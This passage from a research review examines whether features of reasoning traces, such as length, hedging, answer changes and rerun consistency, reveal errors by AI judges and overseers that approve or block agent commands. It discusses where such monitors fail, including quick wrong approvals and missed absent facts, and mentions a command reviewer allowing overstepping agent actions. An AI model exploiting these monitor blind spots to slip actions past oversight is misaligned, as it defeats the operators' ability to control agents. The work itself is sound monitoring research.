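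This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because problems with the same difficulty rating may not be equally hard for OpenThinker2. Suppose the model uses 3,000 tokens on each of half the problems at one level and gets 95% of them right, but uses 6,000 on each of the others and gets 65% right. Length would then predict errors within that level with an AUROC of 0.73, even though it reflected only difficulty. The test shows that trace length contains information missing from the difficulty ratings, but not that length predicts errors independently of difficulty. That information is still useful to an operator, who will rarely have a better measure of difficulty.

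A stricter test would be to give a model the same question many times and check whether its longer attempts are wrong more often than its shorter ones. Devic and colleagues collected only one answer per question under each prompt. Althoubi collected eight, but the AUROCs he reports compare answers to different problems as well as answers to the same one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models fall into unfocused loops when they go wrong, which would make longer attempts at the same question less accurate. But their averages are equally consistent with harder cases leading to both longer reasoning and more errors.

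These studies therefore support treating a long trace as a sign that a question is hard for the model answering it. They do not show whether a long attempt at a given question is less trustworthy than a short attempt at the same question.

If reasoning length mostly reflects difficulty, it should be a weaker signal of error when nearly all the cases are hard, and it is. Devic and colleagues found that both length and stated confidence were worse signals on their most difficult problems, and they warn against relying on length when a model is usually wrong. In the legal study, the difference in length between wrong and right traces was smaller on the harder task for all four models that showed a difference. If an AI overseer receives only cases that an earlier filter rated as difficult, the length of its reasoning will probably be a weaker signal for its operator than the averages in these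 papers suggest.

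## Do hedges, revisions and changes of answer reveal an error?

Words of doubt in a reasoning trace add little information about errors beyond what the trace's length provides. Corrections are more informative, but in the models tested so far they accompany right answers more often than wrong ones. The best-supported sign of an error is a change of answer when the model has to redo the last part of its reasoning.

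### Counting changes of answer

A trace rarely contains a provisional answer after every step, so researchers have to extract one. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* cuts off each finished trace after every sentence and forces the model to answer, as Scalena and colleagues did. It also records the answer the model gives with no reasoning. It counts a change whenever two neighboring answers differ.

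Suppose an overseer's successive answers are allow, allow, block, allow, block, block, block. The answer changes three times, but the first "block" lasts only one sentence. To filter out such brief changes, the researchers also do a second count, which includes a change only if the new answer holds for several sentences in a row. If two sentences are enough, this trace has one lasting change.

The table gives the range across four Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-20B at two effort settings.

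| Task | Traces with no change | Average changes | Average lasting changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 50–68% | 2.2–4.3 | 0.4–0.8 |
| Numeric answer | 8–31% | 6.8–13.8 | 1.1–2.7 |
| Writing a search query | 54–88% | 0.2–0.9 | 0.0–0.4 |
| Choosing a tool | 87–99% | 0.0–0.8 | 0.0–0.1 |

In at least half of the multiple-choice traces, the model ended with the answer it would have given without reasoning and never switched away from it while reasoning. The answer almost never changed when the model chose one tool from a fixed list, which is probably the closest of these tasks to choosing between "allow" and "block". If overseers behave the same way, the count of answer changes would be zero for nearly every verdict and couldn't be used to rank them. Answers to numeric problems change often, but most of those changes are flickers.

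The study doesn't compare the counts with the accuracy of the answers. The method also requires control over where the reasoning stops. Operators have that control over models they run on their own machines, but usually not over commercial models whose reasoning is hidden.

### Do answers vary more on problems the model gets wrong?

In *Beyond the Last Answer*, Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025) checked variation in a model's answers against its errors. They cut each reasoning trace at words that often open a new line of reasoning, such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". From each cut, they let the model continue reasoning to a new final answer rather than forcing it to answer at once. They measured the spread of these answers by their entropy, which is 0 bits if they all agree and 1 bit if they split evenly between two values.

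Seven open models worked on the 2024 and 2025 problem sets from AIME, a hard high-school mathematics contest. In both sets, average entropy was higher on problems that the model originally answered wrong.

The comparison is between different problems, so hard problems could cause both the spread and the errors. Hammoud and colleagues report averages but no AUROC, so it isn't clear whether entropy would do better than length. Entropy would certainly take more compute, since a trace with twenty cuts needs twenty further completions. An operator with that much compute could instead draw fresh samples and measure their agreement.

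Choosing the most frequent of these answers instead of the original one raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points, or four of a year's 30 problems. In two comparisons, the most frequent answer did worse by one or two problems. Still, a model that ends up wrong could sometimes have reached the right answer from an earlier point in its reasoning.

### How often does a model abandon a right answer?

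Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, measured how often a model reaches the right answer and then changes to a wrong one. They forced a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, to answer after every 512 tokens of its reasoning on MATH-500 problems, and counted the traces that had the right answer at some point in the first 2,048 tokens but ended with a wrong one.

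In eight attempts at each of 367 problems, the small DeepSeek model abandoned a right answer in 100 of 2,936 traces, or 3.4%. The rate stayed between 1% and 4% under changes to the randomness of the sampling or the rule for reading off the final answer. It was 3.8% on harder olympiad problems and 1.9% for a newer model, Qwen3.5-2B. The DeepSeek model gets roughly 23% of the original problems wrong, so an operator who spotted every abandoned right answer would catch only about 15% of its errors.

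The traces in which the model abandoned a right answer cluster on particular problems. Ten of the 367 problems account for 40% of them. On five problems, the model abandoned a right answer in at least five of its eight attempts. If every problem carried the same risk, we would not expect even one such problem.

Zhou and colleagues also chose 379 points at which the model first held the right answer, regardless of how the trace ended, and let the model continue four times from each. All four continuations kept the right answer at 348 of the points, and accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average. But at the 12 points where the original trace had ended wrong, new continuations kept the right answer only 48% of the time, compared with 98% elsewhere. Abandoning a right answer therefore seems to depend more on the problem than on bad luck in one attempt. If an operator reran an overseer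 on such a case, its answers would probably differ, so checking whether they agree might catch the error.

A change of answer partway through can also be harmless. At 90 of these points, the researchers inserted a false correction into the reasoning, saying that there had been an earlier error and giving a wrong answer as the right one. When they forced an answer immediately afterwards, 32% of the answers were right. When they let the model continue, 94% of the final answers were right, almost the same as without the false correction. Counting changes of answer would therefore have made many traces that ended correctly look doubtful.

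The same study helps explain why long traces are wrong more often. Accuracy among traces that are still running tends to fall as the token count rises, but this can happen without extra reasoning spoiling any answers. Suppose four traces are running and three currently have the right answer. If two of those three finish, accuracy among the traces still running drops from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed.

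Zhou and colleagues separated the two effects by following the same traces over time. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among the small model's unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points. Accuracy dropped 16.8 points because the traces that finished, which were mostly right, left the group, while changes of answer raised it by 8.5. Changes of answer also helped on balance in the ten other combinations of model and setting they tried, although the gain in the one with the largest token budget could be due to chance. This supports reading a long trace as a sign that the problem is hard, rather than that the model has changed a right answer to a wrong one.

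### Do words of doubt predict errors?

Reasoning training makes models express doubt much more often. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to label 15,282 traces from 15 small open models for nine behaviors, such as expressing doubt, correcting an earlier step or testing alternatives. Some of the models also took images as input. Doubt was three to seven times as common in reasoning models as in comparable models without reasoning training.

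For each behavior, the researchers calculated its lift, which is the share of right answers among traces with the behavior minus the share among traces without it. The lift of doubt was −14 points for text problems and −16 for problems with images, so doubtful traces were wrong more often, but the signal is weak. For example, if half of the traces expressed doubt and 70% of all traces were right, a lift of −14 points would mean that 63% of the doubtful traces and 77% of the others were right. Doubt would then have an AUROC of only 0.58.

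Even this weak link between doubt and error seems to come mostly from the difficulty of the problem. Nyandwi and colleagues had Qwen3-4B attempt each of 250 mathematics problems eight times and compared its attempts at the same problem. With the reasoning version, attempts that expressed doubt were right as often as those that didn't, but with the version without reasoning training, they were right 9 percentage points less often.

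Althoubi's evidence that hedge counts are mainly a proxy for length comes from only one model, Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, and one benchmark, MATH-500. Counting hedging words gave an AUROC of 0.807. When he removed the part of the count that an answer's length would predict, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. Hedges per token gave 0.611. Length is an unusually strong signal on this benchmark (0.868), so hedges could add little. They might add more on multiple-choice questions, where length is a weaker signal.

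An operator can also make the signal useless by accident. When Nyandwi and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to express doubt at every step, between 94% and 99% of its traces contained doubt, so its presence barely distinguished one trace from another. Accuracy also fell on all three tests, though the drop on one could be due to chance. Telling an overseer to mention every reservation might have the same effect.

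### Doubts and checks

A doubt may matter less if the model goes on to check it. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, tried to capture this with a hedge-to-verify ratio:

ratio = hedges / (checks + 1)

Checks are words such as "verify" and "recheck". A trace with six hedges and one check scores 3, while one with six hedges and five checks scores 1. The ratio is a rough version of the idea because it counts a check equally even if the check came before the doubt or concerned something else.

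The researchers built a separate word list for each model from about 90 of its traces, without needing to know which answers were right. They tested seven models on three benchmarks, using almost entirely multiple-choice questions. Four of the models provide full reasoning traces, and the other three (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) provide only summaries. The table gives average AUROCs.

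| Signal | Full traces | Summaries | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace length | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Stated confidence | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Length plus confidence | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Ratio plus confidence | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Pandey and colleagues didn't repeat Althoubi's test of removing the effect of length. But the ratio beat length in 15 of the 21 combinations of model and benchmark, which would be surprising if it were only a noisy substitute for length. So the balance of doubts and checks probably carries some information of its own, at least in full traces. With summaries, the ratio did no better than length on average. Once stated confidence is included, the ratio's overall advantage over length is small enough to be due to chance.

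Traces with no hedges were the most useful group. They made up 25% of the total, and 96% of their answers were right. Overall accuracy was about 80%, so they contained only about 5% of the errors. One of the researchers reviewed the group's 54 apparent errors and judged that only 8 were real, attributing the rest to faulty answer keys or ambiguous questions. This review makes the group look a little too good, because nobody checked whether any answers marked right were actually wrong.

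An operator could use this to skip rechecking verdicts without hedges, but how much work that saves depends on the model. Claude's summaries contained no hedges in 53% of cases, compared with 4% for the full traces of the small Qwen3-4B. Gemini had only seven cases without hedges, and three were marked wrong.

### Corrections usually go with right answers

Nyandwi and colleagues found that traces in which the model corrected itself were right more often than those without a correction, by 12 points on text problems and 20 points on problems with images. In repeated attempts at the same mathematics problem, the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B was right 27 points more often when it corrected itself. With models like these, an operator who escalated verdicts because they contained a correction would be rechecking the ones more likely to be right.

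This differs from the result for students who changed exam answers. Their changes helped, but they probably still did worse on the changed answers than on the rest. One reason for the difference may be that most corrections in traces fix a single step, such as a slip in arithmetic, while the students changed whole answers. Another may be that many traces without a correction contain a mistake that the model never detected. Among traces in which GPT-4o found at least one flaw, those with a self-correction were right 39 percentage points more often.

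The size of these differences is uncertain because GPT-4o saw the correct answer while it labeled the traces. It may have been more likely to label a revision a correction when the final answer was right. The same problem affects one of the behaviors with the highest lift, in which a trace sounds as certain as its reasoning deserves. The researchers call this confidence calibration. On text problems, answers were right 99.6% of the time when GPT-4o found this behavior and 20% of the time when it didn't. The researchers point out that GPT-4o rarely applied the label to lucky guesses, where the answer was right but the reasoning was faulty, but GPT-4o also decided which answers were lucky guesses. An operator has no answer key to give the labeling model, so figures this high are unlikely in practice.

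Corrections may also become less informative as models improve. Their lift fell from 30 points at 2 billion parameters to 6 points at 32 billion in one family of models that take images.

### The shape of uncertainty over a trace

An operator with access to a model's internals can track how uncertain the model is about each next token instead of reading the words. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, did this with six measures of uncertainty. For each measure, they calculated the average in the early, middle and late parts of the trace, the slope of a straight line fitted to the whole series, and how well that line fits. They then trained a simple statistical model to predict from the resulting 30 numbers per trace whether the answer was right.

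Wrong traces were generally more uncertain throughout, and their uncertainty fell less as they went on. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, the best AUROC for each of five small models was between 0.73 and 0.81. On a set of logic puzzles it was between 0.52 and 0.80, and for two of the models the uncertainty profile was barely better than guessing.

Using only the first 300 tokens, the method reached an AUROC of up to 0.80 on GSM8K. Such an early signal would be valuable if it let an operator stop a bad verdict, but GSM8K's grade-school problems are short, so for some models 300 tokens may have been most of the trace. The method also needs past cases with known outcomes to train on, and the researchers trained it separately for each model and dataset.

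They didn't compare the profile with length. *U-Space* provides some reassurance, since average uncertainty about the next token predicted errors almost as well among traces of similar length as it did overall. An operator wouldn't need all 30 numbers, because profiles based on a single measure, such as how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, reached AUROCs of up to 0.78.

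### Redoing the last quarter

Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, test an answer by cutting the reasoning trace three quarters of the way through, having the model write a new ending, and checking whether the answer stays the same. They call this prefix consistency. It needs no access to token probabilities, and writing a new ending usually takes much less compute than generating a whole new trace.

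They tried it with five reasoning models on three mathematics contests and a set of olympiad-level science problems. Right answers reappeared more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and problem set. On the science problems, GPT-OSS-120B repeated 66% of its right answers and 22% of its wrong ones. A 9-billion-parameter model had the smallest gap, also on the science problems, repeating 45% of its right answers and 38% of its wrong ones.

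When a signal has only two values, here same or different, its AUROC is 0.5 plus half the gap between the two rates. For GPT-OSS-120B on the science problems, that is 0.5 + 0.44/2, or 0.72. Across the 20 combinations, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.80. In 15 of them, prefix consistency did better than every other signal the researchers tried, including stated confidence and several measures based on token probabilities.

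These figures are more impressive than they look because they come from comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem. Most AUROCs for length are raised by differences in difficulty between problems, which can't affect these figures. Prefix consistency wasn't compared with length, so nobody has shown directly that it works better. But length appears to work mainly by identifying hard problems, while prefix consistency still works among attempts at the same problem.

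Counting only repeated answers can select the right answer even when most attempts are wrong. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model gives the right one in 30 of 100 attempts. With the rates above, about 20 of the 30 right answers would reappear, as would about 16 of the 70 wrong ones. The right answer would therefore win by about 20 to 16, instead of losing an ordinary majority vote by 70 to 30.

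The method's weakness is that the model continues from the first three quarters of the original trace, so it will probably repeat any mistake already made there. On the 2025 AIME problems, GPT-OSS-120B repeated 62% of its wrong answers. An overseer that settles on "allow" in its first sentence might repeat almost all of its wrong answers, just as the models that chose tools hardly ever changed their choice. An operator could cut the trace earlier, but the compute needed would then approach that of a fresh sample.

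An operator who wants more information than length provides should therefore give more weight to whether the answer changes on a rerun than to anything in the original text. A high ratio of doubts to checks may add some information when the full trace is available. The operator shouldn't count corrections against a verdict unless their own past cases show that corrections are associated with errors.

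## Do the signals hold when a model judges someone else's work?

Process signals look weaker when a model judges someone else's work than when it answers questions. In a small model that checks claims, the errors in the longest traces were mostly wrong rejections, while those in the shortest were mostly wrong approvals. An operator who reviews the longest traces first can therefore end up catching mostly wrong rejections, which are the less harmful errors. Reviewers watching coding agents grew doubtful about both good and bad work, and the number of rounds a panel takes depends heavily on its stopping rule.

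### Starting from someone else's argument

A model answering a hard question has to work out the steps itself, which tends to lengthen its trace. A judge receives finished work and can approve it without repeating any of the steps, so a hard case may produce a short trace if the work looks plausible.

The right verdict is also harder to establish, because people often disagree about which of two chatbot replies is better. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites agreement rates of only 63% and 66% between human annotators on two well-known test sets.

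An unreliable answer key makes a signal look worse than it is. Suppose 200 of an overseer's 1,000 verdicts are wrong, and the key mislabels one in ten of the wrong verdicts and one in ten of the right ones. A signal that flagged exactly those 200 should have an AUROC of 1, but it would score 0.83 against this key.

Feng and colleagues measure consistency, which doesn't require an answer key. They show a judge the same two replies twice, in opposite orders, and count how often its preference changes. Some pairs came from models of very different ability, and others came from a single model, so the replies were closer in quality. AI judges were about three times as inconsistent on the close pairs. Even the best judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, changed their preference in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases.

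People slowed down on the close pairs too. Twenty graduate-level researchers averaged 10.4 minutes per comparison on those pairs and 7.3 minutes on the easier ones. Without an answer key, nobody can tell whether the slower comparisons were also less accurate.

### Quick approvals and slow rejections

ThinknCheck is a one-billion-parameter model that decides whether a document supports a claim. It writes a short rationale and then answers yes or no, where "yes" is equivalent to an approval. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) sorted the model's verdicts on a test set of 29,300 claims into ten equal groups by rationale length and calculated the balanced accuracy of each group. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims the model accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects.

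Balanced accuracy was highest for rationales of medium length. For short rationales, recall (the share of supported claims that the model accepts) was higher than precision (the share of accepted claims that are supported), which means wrong approvals outnumbered wrong rejections. For the longest rationales, precision was higher than recall, so wrong rejections were more common.

If an overseer of agent commands behaved like this, an operator who rechecked the longest traces would mostly find harmless commands that the overseer had blocked. The dangerous commands it had allowed, which are the more serious errors, would more often have short traces.

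The quick mistakes often involved claims that reused the document's wording. For example, a document might say a company planned to open a factory in 2024, while the claim says it opened one. A judge that only matches words will accept the claim immediately. The slow mistakes tended to come from excessive caution or from failing to combine evidence from several places. Rao and colleagues don't think length itself causes the errors, since harder claims that need more evidence also tend to have longer rationales.

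Length can also look useless when accuracy peaks at medium lengths. Suppose a judge's traces fall into three equal groups, and it is wrong on 30% of the short ones, 15% of the medium ones and 30% of the long ones. Length then has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, although it carries information about errors. Distance from the middle would score 0.59. An operator should therefore plot error rates against length, separately for approvals and rejections, before relying on a single number.

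One small model is weak evidence for a general rule. ThinknCheck learned to write rationales by imitating GPT-4o-mini, and Rao and colleagues kept only the training examples that GPT-4o-mini had judged correctly. A larger reasoning model, which learns for itself how long to deliberate, may behave differently. Gomes and McPeak observed that struggling command reviewers spent more tokens and gave worse answers, which fits the long end of the curve, but they didn't separate wrong approvals from wrong blocks.

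### Doubt while watching a coding agent

A reviewer's growing doubt might reveal an error even if the length of its reasoning doesn't. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 difficult programming tasks. An agent attempted each task, and a reviewer built on the same model estimated the chance of success. Reviewers could read the project's files but couldn't run the tests. Some gave estimates before the work began, some during it, and some after reading the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). Another group had instructions to look for bugs in the finished patch before estimating.

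| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate for finished patch | AUROC before work | AUROC after work | AUROC after bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Reviewers who read the finished patch were far too confident, and they distinguished good patches from bad barely better than guessing would. They did slightly worse than reviewers who had seen only the task, perhaps because a plausible patch is reassuring. With 100 tasks, each AUROC is uncertain by about ±0.12 or more, so the differences between columns could be due to chance.

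Reviewers estimated the chance of success a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each task. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 17%, and GPT's from 67% to 47%, but the estimates fell by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. Claude's fell slightly more on the successes (46 points compared with 38), so a larger drop was, if anything, a weak sign of success. Gemini's estimates ranked the tasks a little better from the halfway point (0.64), but the size of the drop had no clear relationship with the outcome. An operator who interrupted an agent whenever its reviewer's estimate dropped would have stopped successful and failing runs at similar rates.

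Reviewers told to hunt for bugs took 23.4 steps on average instead of 12.7, and their estimates were better calibrated. In one case, a patch that failed had added a field to the list of data that a library catalog fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct. The bug hunter noticed that a later function would leave the field out of the response, and gave it 25%.

For Claude and Gemini, bug hunting lowered the estimates more for bad patches than for good ones, although this too could be chance. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for all patches, which an operator could achieve without the bug hunt by rescaling the original estimates. The step counts compare two kinds of review, so they can't show whether longer reviews of either kind are more likely to be wrong.

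### Does more effort make a better judge?

More reasoning helps judges on some tasks and hurts them on others. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models on choosing the better of two replies, with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning raised the average accuracy of the largest model, which has four billion parameters, from 79% to 90% over four categories. It also made that model's choices more consistent when the researchers added irrelevant cues, such as a sentence claiming that 90% of people preferred one of the replies.

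The gain was much smaller for questions about safety, where reasoning raised the same model's accuracy from 84% to 88%. A written checklist without reasoning raised it to 95%. Jayarao and colleagues explain this by saying that safety judgments depend on a specific policy, which a checklist spells out. Deciding whether an agent may run a command is a similar task, so an operator may gain more from clearer rules than from longer deliberation.

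Small language models sometimes judged mathematics more accurately without reasoning. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave judges a question, a reference answer and a student model's solution, and allowed either 10 tokens for a quick verdict or up to 8,192 for reasoning and a verdict. Of the 13 judges that could work with or without reasoning, 8 were more accurate on mathematics when they gave quick verdicts. Reasoning was better for 8 of the 13 on general questions, such as working out what a pronoun refers to. On one set of pronoun puzzles, it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71% to 95%.

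The mathematics result may be partly due to the instructions. The prompt for quick verdicts told judges to look only at the final answer, which is also how Laddha and colleagues determined the right verdict. A judge with room to reason may have rejected a correct answer because it found fault with the steps, and that would have counted as an error.

Newer models performed almost the same at different effort settings. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, marked 600 answers to very hard questions, using both low and default effort. Average accuracy differed by 0.1 percentage points, and the balance between wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting answers didn't clearly change.

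These judges also had the correct answer in front of them, which an overseer of agent actions does not have. They were right 96.5% of the time on average, so extra reasoning had little left to improve. The verdicts used to score them also came partly from the judges themselves. If at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and effort setting agreed on an item, their verdict counted as correct, even if it was wrong.

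Changing the effort setting still reversed 2% of individual verdicts. Each verdict was either "correct" or "incorrect", so when two differ, one must be wrong. With an error rate of 3.5%, the reversed 2% would contain about 29% of a judge's errors. Running a judge at two settings and rechecking the disagreements would be an efficient use of a reviewer's time. The true share of errors is probably lower, because shared mistakes don't show up against the key. Some of the reversals would probably also occur between two runs at the same setting.

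Effort can improve one kind of judgment while making another worse. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models review recordings of AI agents operating a computer by mouse and keyboard. For each step, the model judged which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. People labeled the same steps. The table shows how well GPT-5.6 Sol matched those labels on two of these questions, scored out of 100 with equal weight given to "yes" and "no" labels even when one is rare.

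| Effort setting | Output tokens per task | Was the subgoal completed? | Was the subgoal feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,069 | 67.8 | 67.5 |
| Low | 2,706 | 86.8 | 65.9 |
| Medium | 3,631 | 91.3 | 64.1 |
| High | 4,900 | 93.3 | 65.8 |
| Max | 12,004 | 94.3 | 61.9 |
| Human reviewers | – | 97.6 | 91.6 |

With more reasoning effort, the model became much better at recognizing completed subgoals but somewhat worse at recognizing impossible ones. People labeled 15.3% of cases infeasible, while the model labeled 9.7% infeasible without reasoning and 5.1% at maximum effort. At maximum effort, it could therefore have caught at most about a third of the infeasible cases. This may be because a model that reasons for longer finds more ways a goal might still be reachable. The pattern didn't hold for GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in the family, which had the same feasibility score without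 reasoning and at maximum effort.

Missing an obstacle is similar to missing the reason to block a command, so an operator who raises the effort setting should check wrong approvals separately. The average score could improve even as wrong approvals increase. None of these comparisons shows whether a judge's longer traces are wrong more often at a fixed setting.

### Confidence and conformity on panels

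When several judges discuss a case, the discussion provides further signals, such as changes of vote and the number of rounds. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied people and AI models as judges of the same kind of debate. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, and the judges chose the statement they believed.

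Human judges' stated confidence was a useful but modest guide to whether they were right. Their judgments were right 61.3% of the time overall. In the 27.6% of cases where they gave a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, they were right 75.0% of the time, compared with about 56% in the remaining cases. A single cutoff at 85 would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.58.

The AI panels show why a change of vote can be misleading. Carro and colleagues gave each AI judge a true or false background belief about the topic, so that panels would start divided. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges changed their answers 25% of the time during discussion, compared with 8% for majority judges. When the panel had to reach a consensus, minority judges changed 54% of the time and majority judges 5%.

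So a change of vote on these panels mainly indicated that the judge had been outnumbered. Minority judges with the true belief were more confident on average than those with the false one, but they gave in more often (29% compared with 21%). That difference could be due to chance. Requiring consensus reduced the panels' accuracy from 49% to 44%. Accuracy was low in both cases because the researchers had planted so many false beliefs. Real panels might conform less when their members form their own views.

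Mixed panels did better. When Carro and colleagues combined different models and gave them different personas, discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58% to 64%. The design can't separate the effect of the models from that of the personas. Still, when copies of one model agree after a discussion, their agreement is weak evidence, so an operator would do better to record each judge's vote before the discussion begins.

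Discussion did little to improve human judges' accuracy. Among people who read a debate and then deliberated with other people, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Among those who deliberated with two AI models, it went from 54.3% to 57.1%. Neither change was distinguishable from chance. Combining people's independent votes, weighted by confidence, gave human judges their highest accuracy, 65.3%.

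Laddha and colleagues also found that discussion reduced accuracy when small models marked answers as correct or incorrect. Their panels of three debated for up to five rounds, and none did better than its strongest member working alone. They suggest that a one-word verdict gives the judges little to discuss, so a confident wrong judge can easily persuade one that was right.

Discussion may help more when each judge can contribute a separate finding. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked panels to find mistakes in long math solutions. Three copies of the openly available model gpt-oss-120b, working together, found them more accurately than the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 did alone. One judge may spot a false claim in step 3 and another a gap in step 14, and the panel can report both.

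### Do rounds measure difficulty or the protocol?

A panel's discussion can vary greatly in length even when the case stays the same. In *12 Angry AI Agents*, Ersoz (2026) had twelve AI agents play the jurors in the 1957 film *12 Angry Men*, in which a lone dissenter persuades the other eleven to acquit a murder defendant. He ran the same case 18 times with two models and three versions of the instructions. The jury never agreed in 17 of the runs.

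Llama-4-Scout's juries averaged 2 vote changes under the standard instructions and 6 under instructions to keep an open mind. GPT-4o's juries averaged 1 under both. Llama's discussions lasted 60 to 72 turns on average, depending on the instructions, and GPT-4o's lasted 44 to 64. The case was the same throughout, so its difficulty doesn't explain any of this variation. The averages are rough, though, because there were only three runs for each combination of model and instructions.

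The stopping rule also shaped these lengths. Ersoz held a vote every twelve turns and ended the discussion after three votes in a row without a change. A jury in which nobody ever changed sides therefore stopped after 36 turns, and every other hung jury stopped 36 turns after the last vote that showed a change. The total length mainly depends on when the jurors stopped changing sides, so a jury that was deadlocked from the start could finish first.

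*Reasoning Jury* uses a more flexible stopping rule. A moderator model ends the discussion when all jurors agree, when a full round brings no new argument, when the jurors start repeating themselves, or when they reach a maximum number of turns. Two discussions of equal length may have ended for opposite reasons. The system records why each one stopped, which would probably be more useful to an operator than the number of turns. It also reports a confidence score based on how far the jurors agreed, but its developers haven't tested whether findings with low scores are more often wrong.

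In a mathematical model of group discussion, the number of rounds can be misleading even when the discussion continues until nobody has anything to add. *You All Need to Hear This* (Bauer and Haret, 2026) models a jury choosing between two options, the better of which has more pieces of evidence in its favor. Each juror starts with a random selection of the evidence and votes for the option that more of it supports. In each round, jurors who disagree with the majority reveal all their evidence for their own side, and everyone takes it into account. The discussion ends when all jurors agree or the dissenters have nothing new to reveal.

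Bauer and Haret prove that, as the group grows, the discussion almost certainly ends within two rounds. Whether it ends correctly depends on how much evidence jurors hold at the start and how lopsided the evidence is. Suppose there are 100 pieces of evidence and each juror starts with 45. Their results then imply the following for a very large group:

| Evidence for the better option | Rounds of discussion | Final verdict |
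|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 0 | right |
| 70 of 100 | 1 | right |
| 65 of 100 | 2 | right |
| 55 of 100 | 1 | wrong |

In the closest case, most jurors initially favor the better option. The minority then reveals all 45 pieces of evidence for the worse one. No juror can hold more than 45 pieces for the better option, so nobody still supports it. The discussion ends before anyone has a reason to reveal the other 55 pieces.

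When 65 pieces of evidence favor the better option, the minority can reveal only 35 against it. A few jurors who happen to hold more than 35 pieces for the better option keep their original opinion, although they are now outnumbered. They reveal the remaining evidence in the second round, and everyone returns to the right verdict. In this model, an operator who escalated the longest discussions would recheck only right verdicts and miss the wrong one, because the jurors agree on it quickly.

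These results describe very large groups of jurors who accept all evidence and never argue strategically. In the case with 65 pieces, only about one juror in 460 starts on the wrong side, so a panel of twelve would usually agree without discussion. The model therefore can't predict how many rounds a small AI panel will need. It does show how such a panel could quickly reach a unanimous but wrong verdict, if the dissenters present their evidence while the majority has no reason to present its own.

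## Which wrong verdicts show no sign of difficulty?

A wrong verdict shows no sign of difficulty when the judge misses the fact that should have changed it. An operator who rechecks only difficult-looking verdicts won't catch these errors. The operator's records will also make difficulty look like a better signal than it is, because they will include only errors from verdicts that looked difficult. If Anthropic's command reviewer showed no sign of difficulty when it allowed overstepping actions in early tests, rechecking only its difficult-looking verdicts would have caught none of those actions.

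### A missing fact gives the judge nothing to doubt

Medical notes provide a direct test of this. AI scribes draft a note from a consultation, and a second model often checks it against the transcript. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 pairs of notes that differ by a single error. In some pairs the flawed note lacks a fact from the consultation, and in the others it contains an added or altered one. The paper measures how often a judge scored the flawed note below the correct one, where 0.5 is chance.

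Eight versions of the judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on missing ones. Unlike an altered fact, a missing fact leaves no sentence for the judge to compare with the transcript.

Asking the judge repeatedly didn't help much. In two of the versions, it gave eight yes-or-no verdicts on each note. If a missing fact had made its verdicts inconsistent, incomplete notes would have received more verdicts against them. But the share of verdicts against a note separated incomplete notes from complete ones with an AUROC of only 0.51, or 0.56 when the instructions also included a question about whether anything was missing.

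These judges answered without reasoning first, so the study can't show whether a missing fact would have lengthened a reasoning trace. The judge did better when it had to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. With a single prompt that gave these instructions and room to reason, it caught 37% of the incomplete notes and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones. An overseer of agent commands might similarly do better if it had to state which machine a command affects before deciding whether to allow it.

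### Errors that every sample repeats

Agreement can't expose an error that comes back every time, as with Koriat's misleading quiz questions. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this a self-consistent error in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took a model's most probable answer to a question, sampled 15 more, and counted the error as self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. They then tested how well several signals separated each kind of error, self-consistent or not, from right answers. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of science questions.

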